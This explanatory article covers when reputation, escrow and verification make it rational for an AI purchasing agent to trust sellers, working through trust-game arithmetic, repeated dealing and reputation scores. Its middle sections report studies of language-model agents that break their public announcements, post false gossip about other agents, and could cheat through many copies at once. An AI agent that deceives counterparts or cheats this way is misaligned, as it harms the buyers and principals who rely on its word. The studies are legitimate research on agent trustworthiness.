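# When reputation, escrow and verification make it rational for an AI agent to trust

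## What trusting a counterpart means and when it pays

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that acts towards a goal without a person approving each step. Some agents buy goods, hire services or hand parts of a task to other agents. Each agent works for a principal, a person or organisation that can answer for the agent's actions. The counterpart is the other party to a deal, and may be a person, a firm or another agent.

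In many such deals, one side pays first and the other performs later. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007), a laboratory study of non-binding promises, describes much of economic life this way. When the two halves of an exchange happen at different times and enforcing the bargain is expensive, the deal needs trust from one party and trustworthiness from the other. Trust means choosing to depend on a counterpart who could gain by letting you down. Trustworthiness is how likely the counterpart is to honour that choice. Either can easily exist without the other, as when a careless buyer trusts a crook or an honest seller fails to attract customers.

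Suppose a buyer's agent wants a dataset cleaned. The work is worth $150 to the buyer. A seller offers to do it for $100, paid in advance, and the work would cost the seller $70. Once the buyer has paid, the seller can do the work or keep the money without doing it.

| What happens in the $100 job | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | $0 | $0 |
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | +$50 | +$30 |
| Buyer pays, seller keeps the money | −$100 | +$100 |

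According to game theory, the agent should not pay if it and its counterpart are selfish strangers who will meet only once. People facing a similar choice in laboratory experiments are much more trusting than the theory predicts, but it isn't obvious that an agent should copy them. Reputation records, verified identities, escrow and similar mechanisms can change the answer, and how much they change it depends on fairly simple arithmetic.

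### The trust game

Economists usually study this problem through the trust game, also called the investment game. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced it in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). A sender and a receiver start with $10 each, and neither knows who the other is. The sender passes on any amount *s* between $0 and $10, and the experimenter triples it, so the receiver gets 3*s*. The receiver then chooses an amount *r* to send back, and the game ends.

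The sender finishes with 10 − *s* + *r* and the receiver with 10 + 3*s* − *r*. Their combined total is 20 + 2*s*, so each dollar sent adds two dollars, and the total is highest when the sender sends all $10. EconPort (2006), a teaching site for experimental economics, works through that case. The transfer leaves the sender with nothing and the receiver with $40. If the receiver then returns between $10 and $30, neither ends up with less than the $10 they started with.

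If both players care only about money, the receiver keeps all of the 3*s*, whatever the sender did, because no move follows and every dollar returned is a dollar lost. The sender can foresee that *r* will be zero, which leaves the sender with 10 − *s*, an amount that is largest when *s* is zero. The sender therefore sends nothing, and both finish with $10, without creating the further $20 they could have.

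This method is called backward induction. It leads to the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither player would want to abandon at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) note in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* that the same holds when the players know they will meet a fixed number of times, and they quote a language model that reasoned through the same steps and decided to send nothing.

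The $100 job has the same structure with yes-or-no choices. A seller who has already been paid can keep the full $100, or spend $70 on the work and end up $30 ahead. A selfish seller keeps the $100, so a buyer who expects this doesn't pay, and the two miss out on $80 of joint gain.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that both players care only about their own money and know this of each other. It also assumes that they will never meet again, that nobody else will hear what happened, and that no one can enforce a promise or punish a cheat. Berg and colleagues designed their experiment to meet these external conditions, and they list repeat-game reputation, contractual precommitments and threats of punishment among the explanations it excludes. These are roughly the mechanisms that trust infrastructure is meant to restore.

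### What people do with strangers

People do not play the equilibrium. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary of the 1995 experiment, reports on 32 pairs of Minnesota undergraduates who played once, anonymously, under a double-blind procedure. Thirty of the 32 senders sent something. The average amount sent was $5.16, and five sent the full $10.

The receivers varied much more. Of the 28 whose sender had passed on more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the sender had given up. (A later paper, *Reciprocal Motives*, counts 11 who returned more.) Senders who risked $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who risked $10 got back $10.20. Across all senders, the average loss was about 50 cents.

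A further treatment gave new players a report of what the first 32 pairs had done. Senders in this group sent $5.36 on average and got back $6.46, a gain of $1.10. The rise in sending was not statistically significant, and the improvement in returns was significant only at the 10% level, with 28 pairs, so the evidence is thin but suggestive. The report contained no information about the individual receiver. If the effect is real, it mostly changed how receivers behaved and hardly changed senders' willingness to trust.

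The original experiment had only thirty-two pairs of students, but its basic result has held up. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Senders passed on half their endowment on average, and across the 137 games with figures for returns, receivers gave back 37% of the money available to them, according to Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*. When the experimenter triples the money, a sender breaks even if the receiver gives back a third of it, so a 37% return brings back about $1.11 for each dollar sent. The margin is slim, and the games behind the average did not all use the same rules. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, quote an earlier survey in which the economist Colin Camerer put the return to trust at around zero.

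*Trust games* also reports that the double-blind procedure makes no significant difference to behaviour, which counts against the idea that senders are only trying to impress the experimenter.

Results vary widely around these averages, though. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes two large experiments in which players invested only 29% and 38% of their endowment and got back roughly 60% and 47% of what they invested. This may be partly because receivers in those games started with no money of their own. A sender who relied on the meta-analytic average would have lost about half of every dollar sent. Strangers do not seem to have a fixed rate of honesty that an agent could apply everywhere.

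### What the amount sent measures

People also send money because they like giving it away or enjoy a gamble, so the amount sent doesn't measure trust alone, and 50% is an imperfect human benchmark for it.

One way to separate trust from generosity is to prevent the receiver from returning anything, so that whatever the sender still hands over must be generosity of some kind. *The effects of exposure to images of others' suffering and vulnerability* cites the economist James Cox's finding that people sent about 60% of their money in the trust game and about 36% when nothing could come back. Subtracting the second figure from the first suggests that more than half of what people sent in the trust game was generosity.

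The subtraction is probably too simple. Ashraf and colleagues had the same 359 students in Russia, South Africa and the United States play both versions. Senders passed on an average of 45% of their endowment in the trust game and 24% in the version with no return. Yet 24 of the senders sent less when they could get money back, which should not happen if trust only adds to generosity. Of those who sent anything, only 36% said they expected to make money, while 26% expected to break even and 38% expected a loss. Many of them therefore seem not to have been sending the money as an investment.

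It is less clear which motive matters most, but the same data suggest that trust depends mainly on what senders expect to get back. Background characteristics and attitudes to risk explained 15% of the variation in amounts sent. Adding senders' expectations of return raised this to 58%, while adding generosity instead raised it to 31%.

Kovacs and colleagues reach the opposite ranking with a far larger and more representative sample of 7,236 adults in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the US. Generosity explained about 10% of the variation in how much people sent, while expected returns explained under 5%. Self-interest alone seemed to explain only about 44% of choices. They point out that the earlier study asked people what they expected back on the amount they had chosen to send, which ties the two answers together mechanically. Their own survey asked everyone about the same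 hypothetical $5 or equivalent. The criticism is fair, but their survey measured belief with a single question and no reward for accuracy, which is noisy and would tend to understate how much belief matters. More than 80% of the variation in their data remains unexplained.

Neither study found much effect of risk tolerance. It explained around 1% of the variation in the six-country sample and had no significant effect in the student study. Survey answers about trusting strangers also correlate only weakly with the amounts people send. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly weak link between what language models say and what they do when playing human characters.

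So the human sending rate is a poor target for an agent. An agent tuned to send strangers half its budget because people do would copy people's generosity as well as their judgement, and the principal would pay for that generosity. Some principals may want this, but they would presumably want the agent to ask first.

### The trust threshold

A better starting point is the old definition quoted by Kovacs et al., in which trusting someone means thinking the probability that they will act well is "high enough" to cooperate with them. How high depends on the stakes.

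Let *p* be the probability that the counterpart is honest, *G* the gain if it is, and *L* the loss if it is not. Trusting yields *G* with probability *p* and costs *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it is worth

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is positive whenever

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. In the $100 job, the buyer stands to gain $50 or lose $100, so the threshold is 100/150, or about 67%. On average, paying in advance gains the buyer $35 if the seller is 90% likely to deliver, but loses $10 if the seller is 60% likely to deliver, even though that seller is probably honest.

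For a simple purchase paid in advance the formula reduces to the price divided by the value of the work. If the seller cut its price to $80, which would still leave it a $10 profit, the threshold would fall to 53%. Bargains are easier to trust, other things equal. (Other things are often not equal, since a seller who never intends to do the work can afford to quote any price it likes.)

The laboratory game can have the same 67% threshold as the $100 job. If a sender passes all $10 to a receiver who will either split the tripled money evenly or keep it, the sender gains $5 or loses $10. In the original experiment, 12 of 28 receivers, or 43%, returned more than the sender had given them. If sellers behaved like those students, the buyer should keep its money, because 43% is below the threshold.

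A real agent would have to adjust the inputs before using the formula:

- The comparison should be with the best alternative, which may be better than doing nothing. If the buyer could get a safe $20 benefit elsewhere, the seller's honesty would bring only $30 more than that, cheating would cost $120, and the threshold would rise to 80%.
- The loss can be larger than the price. The agent's exposure is everything it can lose if the counterpart cheats. If the seller also needs a password whose misuse would cost the buyer another $200, the loss becomes $300 and the threshold 86%.
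- Averages are the right guide for an agent that makes many small purchases. They are a worse one for a single deal large enough to ruin the principal, where some extra caution is justified.

People seem to want better odds before trusting someone than the money alone would justify. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2003) asked participants for the lowest probability of a good outcome at which they would give up a sure payoff. Participants demanded a higher probability when the outcome depended on another person's choice than when it depended on chance, with the same money at stake. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues repeated the comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and again found people generally less willing to take a risk on a person than on chance. They call this betrayal aversion, meaning that being cheated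 hurts people beyond the loss of money.

An agent seems to have little reason to weigh the hurt of betrayal when deciding whether to trust, unless its principal feels that hurt too. So at the same odds and stakes, it has some reason to trust more readily than a cautious person would, though it also has some reason to trust less readily than a generous one.

### Two ways infrastructure can help

Trust is rational when the probability of honesty exceeds the threshold. Infrastructure can make trust rational by making honesty more likely or by reducing the loss from cheating, which lowers the threshold.

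If the buyer thinks the seller is only 50% likely to deliver, paying in advance loses $25 on average. An arrangement that raised the chance of delivery to 80% would make the job worth $20 on average. Limiting the buyer's loss to $25 instead would lower the threshold to 25/75, or 33%, and make the job worth $12.50 even at a 50% chance of delivery.

Limiting the loss also protects a buyer who misjudges a seller. If a buyer thinks a seller is 75% reliable when the true figure is 60%, and the full $100 is at risk, the buyer expects to make $12.50 per job but loses $10 on average. With the loss limited to $25, the same buyer still makes an average of $20 per job. This matters a lot if the agent's evidence about its counterparts is weak, or if someone has an interest in falsifying it.

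Neither approach is free. If the buyer pays a $5 fee whatever happens, the gain in the original job falls to $45 and the loss rises to $105, which raises the threshold from 67% to 70%. Infrastructure is worth using only if it improves the odds or cuts the loss by enough to cover its cost, and on small purchases it may not.

The probability that matters is the chance that this counterpart will actually deliver. Infrastructure can raise it by giving the seller a reason to deliver, or by helping the buyer find a seller who would have delivered anyway. A mechanism that only makes the buyer more confident leaves the buyer worse off than if it had stayed suspicious.

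The main tools act on the inequality by making honesty more likely, and some also reduce the buyer's loss if the seller cheats. With repeated dealing, a seller who cheats today gives up the profit on tomorrow's jobs. A reputation system, a shared record of past conduct, extends that penalty to jobs from buyers the seller has not met yet and helps the present buyer avoid known cheats. Verified identity ties the record, and any legal liability, to someone who cannot simply come back under another name. An audit trail, a record of actions that someone can check later, mainly raises the chance of getting caught, though it can also reduce the loss if it gives the buyer the evidence to recover its money. In escrow, a third party or a program holds the payment until the agreed conditions are met. This reduces the loss, because the buyer can get its $100 back if no work arrives, and encourages honesty,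 because a seller who delivers nothing does not get paid.

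## Working out whether future dealings will keep a counterpart honest

Repeated dealing is the simplest of these tools, because it needs only a buyer that remembers who cheated it. Suppose the buyer in the $100 job has a similar dataset to clean every month. It pays the same seller in advance each time, and if the seller ever keeps the money without doing the work, the buyer never hires it again.

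### What the seller stands to lose

An honest seller earns $30 a round, but later rounds count for less than this one, partly because people prefer to have money sooner and partly because there may be no later rounds. The discount factor, written δ, covers both reasons. It is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A seller with a discount factor of 0.9 values $30 next month at $27 today, and $30 the month after at $24.30. The whole stream of honest profits is worth

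30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30 / (1 − δ).

A seller who cheats gets $100 now and nothing afterwards, while an honest seller earns $30 on every deal, starting now. If the seller values each deal at δ times the one before it, staying honest is worth 30 / (1 − δ) dollars. That is at least $100 when δ is at least 0.7.

If the seller doesn't mind waiting for its money, the discount factor δ is the chance that another job will follow this one. A δ of 0.7 then means that the seller expects about 3.3 jobs in all, and 0.9 means that it expects ten. A buyer's agent can often roughly estimate δ from how regularly its principal needs the work.

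Comparing what cheating saves with what it costs gives the same answer. Cheating saves the seller $70 of work today and costs it the profit on every later job, which is worth $270 at δ = 0.9. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, describe a valuable relationship as a bond that a trader forfeits by cheating, and add that a trader would give it up for a large enough gain. Here the bond is worth $270, so the seller will do $70 of work to keep it but would walk away from a prepaid job that needed $300 of work. Ten good small jobs are therefore weak evidence about how a seller will behave on a big one.

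The price matters too, because a seller whose costs are fixed has reason to stay honest only if δ is at least the cost of the work divided by the price. At a price of $80, the seller would need a discount factor of 0.875, because it would have only $10 a round to lose. A low price lowers the buyer's trust threshold but also weakens the seller's reason to be honest, so a buyer that relies on repeat business should be wary of bargaining too hard.

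At δ = 0.9, the buyer can deter cheating with a temporary boycott. Losing the next three jobs would cost the seller about $73 in present value, slightly more than the $70 it saves by cheating. A temporary boycott is probably the better rule for an agent that can't always tell cheating from an honest failure, since a permanent one would eventually cut it off from every seller that fails even once.

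The prospect of later jobs also changes the buyer's calculation. Suppose a seller that delivers once will keep delivering, and the buyer's discount factor is also 0.9. Finding such a seller is worth $50 a round, or $500 in total after discounting, while a bad seller costs the buyer $100 once. The trust threshold for the first job therefore drops from 67% to 100/600, or about 17%. It can then be worth paying a seller that will probably cheat, to find out whether it delivers. But the 17% figure holds only if bad sellers cheat at the first opportunity, and a seller that plans ahead may wait for a larger payment.

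### A known last job

The calculation so far assumes that another job might always follow. Suppose both sides know the contract covers exactly twelve jobs. The twelfth is then a one-off deal in which the seller has no future business to protect, so the buyer won't pay for it. Nothing that happens in the eleventh job can change that, so the seller has nothing to protect there either. By backward induction, the same reasoning applies to every earlier job, and the buyer never pays.

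In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Zhu, Lin and colleagues prove the same result for a group whose members change partners every round. If everyone knows which round is the last, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is to cheat every time, even when every member can see everything the others have done.

An uncertain ending does less damage than a known one. If there is a 10% chance each month that the jobs will stop, δ can still be as high as 0.9. So a buyer has a reason either to avoid telling the seller which job will be the last or to pay for that job only on delivery. It is more worrying when only the seller knows which job will be the last, for example because it plans to close.

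Even when there is no last round, a high discount factor makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the seller expects the buyer to stop hiring it whatever it does, it will cheat when it gets the chance, and a buyer who expects that won't pay. Neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so this is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. The 0.7 condition shows that the seller could have a good reason to deliver, but the buyer also needs some grounds for thinking that the seller expects delivery to bring more work. One easy way to provide them is to tell the seller what will happen if it delivers and what will happen if it doesn't.

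### When the buyer is different every time

Many agents will rarely meet the same counterpart twice. A seller who cheats a stranger loses nothing unless later buyers find out. If they find out with probability *q*, cheating costs the seller *q* × $270 on average at δ = 0.9. That is more than the $70 the seller saves by cheating if *q* is above 70/270, or about 26%.

That is encouragingly low, but it assumes that either every later buyer hears about the cheating or none does. Suppose instead that each later buyer independently has a probability *q* of having heard. A seller that has cheated once then has little reason to reform, because it can keep cheating buyers who haven't heard. It takes $100 from the present buyer and an average of $100 × (1 − *q*) in each later round. Honesty matches or beats this only if *q* is at least 0.7/δ, which is about 78% at δ = 0.9.

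| Seller's discount factor | Minimum *q* if all later buyers hear or none do | Minimum *q* if each later buyer hears separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 78% |
| 0.95 | 12% | 74% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 71% |

If news of cheating reaches either every buyer or none, a patient seller stays honest even when the news seldom gets out. Patience hardly helps when the news reaches only some buyers, because the seller can earn enough from those who haven't heard. A shared record that every buyer consults is closer to the first case, and word of mouth is closer to the second.

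A community can in principle sustain cooperation without a shared record. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example in which members keep cooperating as they change partners, although each knows only what has happened to it personally. Such results depend on contagion. A member who has been cheated starts cheating its later partners, they do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches the member who started it. If that prospect is bad enough, nobody cheats in the first place.

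This would be a bad rule for a purchasing agent, because it requires the agent to punish people who have done nothing wrong, and a single accident could bring down the whole market. It also works less well as the community grows, since the damage takes longer to reach whoever started it. Kandori's other main result is more useful in practice. A community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and the community revises the labels systematically.

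### Merchants and judges

Milgrom, North and Weingast model how such a system could work among medieval merchants. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Traders change partners, and a cheater's next partner is supposed to cheat them in return. The cheater must accept this and play honestly in that round, after which everyone treats them normally again.

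If everybody knows what everybody else has done, this is a subgame perfect equilibrium whenever

δ ≥ the larger of β / (1 + β) and (α − 1) / (1 + β).

The second expression ensures that an honest trader stays honest. It compares the extra α − 1 from cheating now with the 1 + β that the trader loses next round, when it suffers a loss of β instead of earning 1. The first expression ensures that an offender is willing to take its punishment, because resisting would only delay it by a round. The result holds however the traders are matched, so it doesn't depend on any two of them meeting again.

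Reputation keeps traders honest only if everyone learns who has cheated. In a large community, telling every trader about every deal would cost too much, and Milgrom and colleagues argue that private judges solved this problem. A judge kept records of traders' conduct and heard disputes, but had little power to make a merchant from a distant city pay. Traders could bring a dispute to the judge only if they had asked about their partner's record before the deal, and the judge could charge a fee for answering. If the partner then cheated, the trader could seek compensation, and a partner who ignored the judgment risked losing the business of everyone who later asked about that partner's record.

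The arrangement gives traders selfish reasons to do things that help everyone else. They check records because otherwise they lose the right to complain, and they bring evidence because they may get their money back. A reputation system that depends on goodwill provides neither incentive. A cheated buyer's agent won't spend $2 assembling evidence if it is strictly self-interested and gets nothing in return, so *q* falls for everybody.

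According to Milgrom and colleagues, the system fails unless the costs of asking about a trader's record, giving evidence, judging and paying compensation are low compared with how often people trade and how much they make from it. Software should make asking much cheaper than it was in the twelfth century, but judging whether a dataset is properly clean may still cost too much for a $100 job. A judge may also threaten to damage an honest trader's reputation unless the trader pays a bribe. The system can survive some of these threats, but Milgrom and colleagues don't claim to have covered them all.

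The historical account is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions, rather than private arrangements among merchants, enforced contracts at the fairs that inspired the model. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but anyone who wants to run an agent marketplace without courts can't safely cite the Champagne fairs as proof that a market has worked without them.

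### Gossip among language models

All this theory assumes that players understand their incentives. Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models do, with a framework called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network). In its main game, a donor can pay 1 to give a recipient 5, or can refuse. Each player then switches roles and moves to a new partner, and no pair meets twice. If *c* is the cost of giving and *b* is the benefit of receiving, a donor who cooperates, and whose later partners do the same, gets −*c* now, +*b* next round, −*c* the round after, and so on. This is worth (δ*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ²), so cooperation can be rational if δ is at least *c*/*b*. The $100 job had the same kind of threshold, the $70 cost of the work divided by the $100 price.

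Whether cooperation is actually an equilibrium depends on who can see what. Zhu and colleagues compare three conditions for games with no last round:

- If only the donor and recipient see the donor's choice, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse. (The proof assumes that other agents react only to public information, which excludes contagion of the kind Kandori relied on.)
- If everyone sees every choice, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ ≥ *c*/*b*.
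- If only the pair see the choice but the recipient posts a public message about it, cooperation is an equilibrium under the same condition, provided that agents condition their choices on the messages and recipients report truthfully.

Universal refusal remains an equilibrium in all three results. The third also has a weakness. In its proof, a recipient's payoff doesn't depend on what it reports, so it neither gains nor loses by telling the truth. The medieval judge's offer of compensation was meant to provide a reason to tell the truth.

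In the experiments, nine agents running on the same model played 36 rounds at a discount factor of 0.99. The prompts told each agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational. When gossip was enabled, the recipient wrote a public message and chose its tone from five options, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows the share of donors' choices that were cooperative.

| Model | No last round, no gossip | No last round, gossip | Known last round, gossip |
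|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini (chat) | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat (chat) | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick (chat) | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (chat) | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner (reasoning) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct (reasoning) | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (reasoning) | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip made a large difference for every model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, follow incentives more closely than chat models. That seems right, but most of the evidence comes from the games where cooperating doesn't benefit the player. The reasoning models almost never cooperated there, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 96% of choices when the game had a known end. When cooperating could benefit the player, chat models averaged 87% and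 reasoning models 85%. The grouping is also a little odd, because the reasoning group includes two models named "Instruct", a name developers usually give to versions that don't reason at length. Those two cooperated least in the group. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the cleanest comparison because it appears in both modes. With gossip and no last round, it cooperated in 94% of choices without reasoning and 100% with it. In a second game, where both players choose at once, the figures were 68% and 100%.

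A counterpart that follows incentives closely helps the designer of a purchasing agent only if the incentives are right. It will be honest when cheating would lose it future business, and will probably cheat on the last job. A chat model that cooperates regardless of the incentives is more pleasant to deal with, but the buyer can't check or strengthen the source of its honesty.

These rates are not reliable forecasts, for several reasons. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, cooperation can be worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.2, whereas the $100 job needs 0.7, so the experiment made cooperation unusually attractive. Cooperation generally fell at lower discount factors, especially among the reasoning models. The games with "no last round" stopped after 36 rounds, so each agent was the donor only about four times. Results also varied widely between games. LLaMA 4 Maverick's rate fell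 from 94% in the first game to 17% in the second, with gossip in both. The gossip was sometimes false. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and Qwen3 condemned one for refusing when it had given. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Agents that learn by trial and error are a separate case. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained fifteen of them on a repeated dilemma with changing partners. They settled on cheating without reputation but cooperated in about 95% of rounds when it was added. However, the training rewarded each agent directly for a good reputation, and that reward could exceed the gain from cheating. Wu also assumed that agents reported their opinions truthfully. The result is therefore weak evidence that future business alone would have kept them honest.

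Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reciprocity Gradient* why the prospect of future business may not keep an agent honest. What an agent does now changes what others report about it, which changes how strangers treat it much later. Standard learning methods struggle to connect that eventual reward with the original act. In their tests, four such methods ended up behaving the same way towards everyone whenever the task required telling partners apart. A method that traced the effects through the reputation system reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. A buyer therefore can't assume that a counterpart with future incentives will respond to them.

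### Promises in repeated games

Agents can also announce what they will do, and a buyer might hope that repeated play would teach a seller to keep its word. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using GPT-5.2, Claude-Opus-4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose what to do. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

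When all five agents ran on the same model, how often they broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 15% of its announcements in one game and 97% in another. Claude-Opus-4.6 ranged from none to 62%, and Llama-4-Maverick from 10% to 99%. A clean record on one kind of task therefore seems to be poor evidence of how an agent will behave on another. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in the private plan, so they were mostly not last-minute changes, although the plans are text that the models wrote and may not reflect what produced the choice.

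Repetition helped in some games. In a game where diners split the bill and each is tempted to order the expensive meal, Claude acted against its announcement every time in the first round, only 6% of the time in the second, and between 12% and 28% of the time after that. GPT-5.2 stayed above 90% throughout. In another game, where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss to spare the whole group, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to over 33% within a few rounds.

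However, agents sometimes break an announcement in ways that help the others. The Llama agents regularly announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off than the standard equilibrium. A kept announcement isn't always good news either, since an agent can honestly announce that it will contribute nothing. For the $100 job, the buyer should care about delivery and treat the seller's stated intentions as a separate and much weaker signal. This matters more when the two sides run on different models. Shi and colleagues found that some models treated announcements as binding and others as idle talk, and that the resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten.

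### Who the lasting player is

The 0.7 condition applies only if the counterpart will still be around to lose the later jobs. This is usually obvious with a human seller, but an AI agent may have a thousand copies, may run on a new model next week, and may stop existing when the job is finished. ALIGN's agents kept their names and memories for the whole game, so its experiments don't settle whether future dealings would keep less persistent agents honest.

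The idea of reputation as a bond suggests that the buyer should ask who loses money if the cheating becomes known, and whether that party controls what the agent does. An agent that its operator will delete tonight has a discount factor of zero of its own. But if it works for a data-cleaning firm that expects to be in business for years, and buyers hold the firm responsible, the firm still has $270 at stake. The firm then has a reason to choose an honest model, give it suitable instructions and check its work. The agent doesn't need to care about the future, as long as its principal does and can get the agent to act accordingly.

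If buyers attach the record to the individual agent, the principal can retire that agent after a theft and start another under a new name, which makes the record almost worthless as a bond. A principal may also value its reputation but tell its agent to maximise this month's revenue. The principal's concern for its reputation then protects the buyer only if the principal notices what the agent has done and puts it right.

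Another risk is that an agent's copies can all cheat before any news gets out. Suppose a seller normally does one job a round, and so has $270 of future profit at stake at δ = 0.9. If it accepts four prepaid jobs at once and does none of them, it saves $280 of work, which is more than the profit it puts at risk. A human working alone would struggle to win four such jobs at once, but an agent could plausibly take on hundreds in an hour. The buyer therefore needs to know roughly how much prepaid work the principal has yet to finish, as well as how much business the principal expects later.

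Replacing the model behind a seller's agent affects the buyer's evidence more than the seller's incentives. The firm still has as much future business to protect, but its past deliveries are partly evidence of how the old model behaved, and some of that evidence no longer applies. After a major update, it would be sensible for a buyer to keep its view of the firm's motives, trust the agent's record of competence less, and try a small job first.

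The last-round problem returns when a principal is closing down, selling its business or leaving a market. It then has less reason to protect its reputation, even if its agent's behaviour looks unchanged. A buyer that can't tell whose future business is at stake should assume a discount factor of zero. The $100 job is then a one-off deal with a stranger again, and the buyer needs some other reason to think the seller is at least 67% likely to deliver.

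## Reading a reputation record

Other buyers' experience could give a buyer a reason to trust a seller. A record of past jobs helps the buyer work out what kind of seller it faces, and it gives the seller a reputation it could damage by cheating.

A reputation record can deter sellers from cheating and show buyers which sellers are dishonest, but these two effects can work against each other. If the fear of a bad rating kept every seller honest until its last few jobs, honest and dishonest sellers would have identical records, and a buyer would learn nothing by comparing them. If sellers ignored their ratings, the records would show clearly who cheats but wouldn't stop anyone from cheating.

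### How a score is built

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes how eBay calculated its user scores in the early 2000s. Only the buyer and seller in a completed auction could rate each other, and each could leave a positive, neutral or negative rating with a one-line comment. A user's score was the number of different people who had rated them positively minus the number who had rated them negatively, so a repeat customer could raise it only once. eBay showed the score on every listing, but buyers had to click through to see the breakdown and the comments.

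Limiting ratings to people who have actually traded makes fake ratings more expensive but doesn't prevent them. Subtracting negative ratings from positive ones is harder to defend, because it rewards volume. A seller with 1,000 positive ratings and 100 negative ones scores 900, while a seller with 200 positives and no negatives scores 200, even though one in eleven of the first seller's ratings is negative. In 2003 eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings as well. But a percentage ignores volume, so a seller with three good ratings out of three ranks above one with 1,998 out of 2,000. An agent needs both the percentage and the number of ratings.

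The age of the ratings matters too. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, point out that each new job has less effect on a cumulative score as the record grows, which typically makes a good reputation more and more tempting to exploit. After 1,000 good ratings, one failure lowers the percentage from 100% to 99.9%. If the system instead gives each rating 90% of the weight of the next one, the newest rating always carries at least 10% of the total weight, so a new failure takes at least 10 points off a perfect score. However, this score is noisier, because old jobs soon count for almost nothing. Failures fade as well, and after 20 more good jobs the same failure lowers the score by only about one point.

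### From a score to a probability

To judge how likely a seller with a 99% score is to deliver, the buyer has to consider how common honest sellers are and how much more often they have such a score than dishonest sellers do. The probability of delivery is not necessarily 99%.

Let *π* be the share of sellers who are honest, *h* the share of honest sellers with a high score, and *d* the share of dishonest sellers with one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that a seller with a high score is honest:

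*hπ* / (*hπ* + *d*(1 − *π*)).

Suppose half the sellers offering to do the $100 job would deliver, and 90% of the honest sellers and 10% of the dishonest ones have high scores. The probability that a seller with a high score will deliver is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. This is above the 67% threshold, so the buyer should pay, and it gains $35 on average. For a seller with a low score, the probability is only 10%. Without the record, the buyer would put the probability at 50% for every seller and refuse them all. Since half of the sellers have high scores, access to the record is worth an average of $17.50 for each seller the buyer looks up.

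The answer changes a lot if honest sellers are rarer or if dishonest sellers find it easier to get a high score.

| Share of sellers who are honest | Chance a high scorer is honest, if 10% of dishonest sellers score high | Chance a high scorer is honest, if 60% of dishonest sellers score high |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 14% |
| 20% | 69% | 27% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 80% | 97% | 86% |

In the middle column, a high score justifies paying in advance if at least 18% of sellers are honest, while in the right-hand column the threshold is 57%. An agent that moves from a well-policed marketplace to a badly policed one should not carry over a rule such as "pay anyone above 98%", even if the scores look the same.

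### Strangers, records and fixed partners

Bolton and colleagues tested how much a record helps by having 144 students trade for 30 rounds, taking turns as buyer and seller. A buyer could spend 35 cents on an item worth 50 cents, which cost the seller 20 cents to supply. The seller could then ship the item or just keep the money. The buyer stood to gain 15 cents or lose 35, so the trust threshold was 70%, close to that of the $100 job.

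In the strangers market, no buyer met the same seller twice or knew anything about the seller's past. The feedback market matched people in the same way but showed each buyer the seller's full shipping history. In the partners market, each person traded with the same partner throughout.

| Market | Buyers who placed an order | Buyers who placed an order when the seller had no history |
|---|---|---|
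| Strangers | 37% | 65% |
| Feedback | 56% | 77% |
| Partners | 83% | 93% |

The share of possible trades that went through was 2.8 times as high with feedback as without it. It was 1.8 times as high with fixed partners as with feedback, although standard theory predicts that a shared history works as well as a private one.

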